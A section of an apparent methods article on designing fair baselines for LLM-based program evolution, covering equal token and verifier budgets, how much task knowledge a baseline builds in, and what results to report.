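
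### Search on an equal budget

In program evolution systems such as AlphaEvolve, a language model writes programs, an evaluator scores them, and the model revises some of the best. To find out what the evolution adds, researchers compare it with asking the same model for many independent programs. This control serves the same purpose as a random baseline, though it isn't strictly one because it uses a model. It separates the effect of the search from the effect of having many tries.

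Gideoni and colleagues compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system of this kind, with two simple methods on nine mathematical problems, spending $20 per method on each problem. One method sampled programs independently. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run without errors, regardless of their scores. The first matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and the second on six. On ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method, each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem, so any individual result could be luck, but the results overall give little support to the more complicated system.

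An equal budget could mean equal numbers of programs or equal numbers of tokens. A request to revise a program includes that program and often several others, so it uses more tokens than a request for a new one. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, analysed 600 runs of three evolution systems on five tasks. Each evolved program used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, and each independent sample used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gives evolution about six times as many tokens.

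At equal token budgets, the best evolved program scored at most 5% higher than the best independent one in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and task. In the other three, it scored 23% to 28% higher. All three were on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible.

Oved and colleagues' results suggest that evolution's advantage comes more from a faulty verifier than from accounting, which they conclude is often the cause. With equal numbers of programs, evolution's lead was already 6% or less in the same 12 combinations, and equalizing tokens instead lowered the average lead only from 9% to 7%. Rerunning the winning programs revealed a flaw in the scorer. On a task about scheduling 300 transactions, it accepted an evolved program that scheduled only three of them and so scored five times as high as independent sampling.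 Excluding such programs lowered the lead at equal tokens from 7% to 2%.

A small difference in score can also decide whether a solution passes. In Gideoni and colleagues' test of packing 26 circles into a square, independent sampling reached a total radius of 2.632 and ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598, a difference of 0.15%. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt gives 2.635 as the best known result, so a verifier that accepts only new records would have accepted ShinkaEvolve's packing and rejected the one from independent sampling.

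*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that search can help. The researchers gave each method 600,000 tokens of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on each of 40 contest problems, counted every call to the model, and published their predictions before the main runs.

| Method | Programs tested per problem | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 96 | 1426 |
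| ShinkaEvolve (adapted) | 27 | 1402 |
| Repeated refinement | 54 | 1560 |
| FlashEvolve | 41 | 1542 |

Repeated refinement is about as simple as sampling. The model writes a program, receives its test results, revises it a few times and then starts again from the problem statement. This method scored 133 points more than independent sampling with about half as many programs. ShinkaEvolve, which fills its prompts with earlier programs, did no better than sampling. FlashEvolve, Xu and colleagues' system, adds rules for stopping, restarting and building on the best program so far, but these rules brought no measurable gain over plain refinement.

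FlashEvolve also scored higher than sampling on two other sets of problems, but by too little to rule out chance. Even on the contest problems, it led by 260 points on the ten that Xu and colleagues had used to develop it, but by only 67 on the other 30.

These studies agree more than their titles suggest. None gives much reason to prefer a large archive of earlier programs, but feedback from the verifier seems to help on some tasks, so a fair simple-search baseline should include refinement as well as independent sampling. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a study of programs that divide up a mobile network's capacity, similarly reports that evolution kept improving over 64 programs per run, while prompting alone gained little after the first few. However, that comparison counted programs rather than tokens, so evolution probably used more tokens.

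*From Hand-Crafted to LLM-Based Variation Operators in Metaheuristics* (2026), a tutorial on optimisation methods, recommends a baseline that uses no language model but has the same evaluation budget, plus a strong classical method where one exists. A simple program can sometimes produce much of what a language model finds. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (2026) describes a search for quantum error-correcting codes in which 57% of the code descriptions from the first three runs belonged to one simple family. For one code layout, that family has only 5,005 members, so a program could check them all, though only after somebody had recognised the family. All the codes found in that family protect poorly against errors, so the number of codes found is a poor measure of success for both the program and the language model.

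A method without a language model uses no tokens, so its budget has to be matched to the model's in verifier calls, computing time or money. Verifier calls are the natural choice when each check takes a lot of computation, as with DFT. When checks take almost none, money is fairer, and Epoch AI limits spending per conjecture in this way. Publishing both token and verifier-call counts lets readers make either comparison.

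Counting only submissions can miss most of the checks a model makes. A model that can run code may write its own checker, test 40,320 arrangements of queens and submit one that works. Its record then shows one try, and a random sampler given one try has a 1 in 440 chance of success. GPT-5.4 Pro's triangle arrangement in HorizonMath also came from a search program, so the fair baseline is an ordinary search that measures the area as many times. If the evaluator can't count the checks inside the model's code, the baseline should at least get the same computing time.

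### How much knowledge to build in

If a random baseline uses too little knowledge of the task, even a weak model can look good. Suppose a model solves the eight-queens puzzle once in 1,000 tries. That is about 48,000 times the success rate of choosing eight squares at random, but less than half the success rate of randomly placing the queens with one in each row and column.

A baseline that is given too much knowledge becomes a solver. For example, a simple rule solves every board of at least four rows without any search. For eight queens, it places one in each column, in rows 2, 4, 6, 8, 3, 1, 7 and 5. No model can beat a baseline that is always right, so comparing a model with it wouldn't help us tell whether the model was guessing. Other methods are harder to classify as baselines or solvers. One starts from a random arrangement and repeatedly moves a queen to the square in its column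 where the fewest others attack it. This method is partly random and has no built-in solution, but it can easily place a million queens.

Researchers differ on how much information a baseline should use. Yauney and Mimno's baseline uses only the number of questions, the number of possible answers and the number of runs. Yona and colleagues used the training set's answers, which is a lot of information for a method that ignores the question. Their choice is defensible because they wanted to know how predictable the answers were, and models may have learned the same answer frequencies in training. The tutorial's strong classical method can draw on decades of research on the problem.

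How much task knowledge a baseline should contain depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model does more than guess, the baseline should use the answer format and perhaps the simplest stated rules, but no method for solving the task. If the claim is that a model is useful for finding new crystals or codes, the baseline should be the best affordable alternative, however much expertise it contains, because a model can do far better than chance and still be a poor choice for the job. A comparison with the planner LAMA tests only the second kind of claim, so losing to it doesn't mean that a model can't plan. Scores from such solvers belong in a separate column, labeled with the solver's name.

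Two search systems being compared should also start with the same knowledge. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert hints about where to put large circles and which optimisation routine to use. It found its previously published result in all three runs with those hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. Three runs per prompt is a small sample, but a rival given only the minimal prompt could easily look worse than it is.

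The way an expert states the problem can matter more than the search method. Gideoni and colleagues took an inequality for which AlphaEvolve had lowered the best bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When they restated the problem to allow a larger class of functions, all three methods, including independent sampling, reached 0.3482. Their restatement produced an improvement about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's. If they had run the baseline on the old statement and the search on the new one, the improvement would have seemed to come from the search.

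Choosing a sampler involves judgement, so evaluators should do it before they see the model's score. Otherwise they can pick whichever of the three queen samplers makes the result look best, and nobody could prove them wrong, since each is defensible.

### What to report

A reader should be able to rerun the baseline and get the same number. Describing the sampler as "random placement" is too vague, but "an even draw from the 40,320 arrangements with one queen in each row and column" is enough. Publishing the code settles details the description leaves out, such as whether the sampler can repeat an output and what happens to malformed ones. Publishing the random seed too makes the run repeatable.

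A report should state both the number of tries and the rule for choosing among them, because picking the best answer for each task gives a very different baseline from picking the run with the best total score. The count of verifier calls should include failed and repaired outputs and any checks that the model made with its own tools. For methods that use a language model, the report should also give the number of tokens used or the cost. None of the ten well-known agent benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed met all of the team's reporting criteria, which include suitable baselines and measures of statistical uncertainty.

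The uncertainty shows whether the model beat the baseline by more than luck. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks and the sampler has a 20% chance of solving each one within its allowed tries. The sampler will solve 25 or more tasks about 13% of the time, so a score of 25 is weak evidence that a model is better than the sampler. The sampler will solve 30 or more only about 1% of the time. Comparing two models requires the uncertainty in both scores.

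For search systems, most of the uncertainty comes from differences between whole runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ranked three evolution systems on a task that involved sending data between cloud servers. EvoX came last when each system had a single run and first when each could keep the best of 40. Repeating the runs would reduce the noise in either ranking but wouldn't make the two agree, so the number of runs should be reported with the score. Xu and colleagues estimate that even with three runs per method on 40 problems, they could detect only differences of about 61 points or more, and 61 points is almost half of refinement's lead over sampling.

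A complete entry can be short. For the eight-queens puzzle, it might read: "Even draw from 40,320 arrangements, with repeats allowed; code and seed published; 100 tries, 100 verifier calls, any success counts; 20.4%, calculated exactly." If an exact calculation is impossible, the entry should give the raw counts. For instance, no successes in 60,000 tries means an upper limit of 0.005% per try, which a reader can use to work out what the sampler might achieve with any number of tries.
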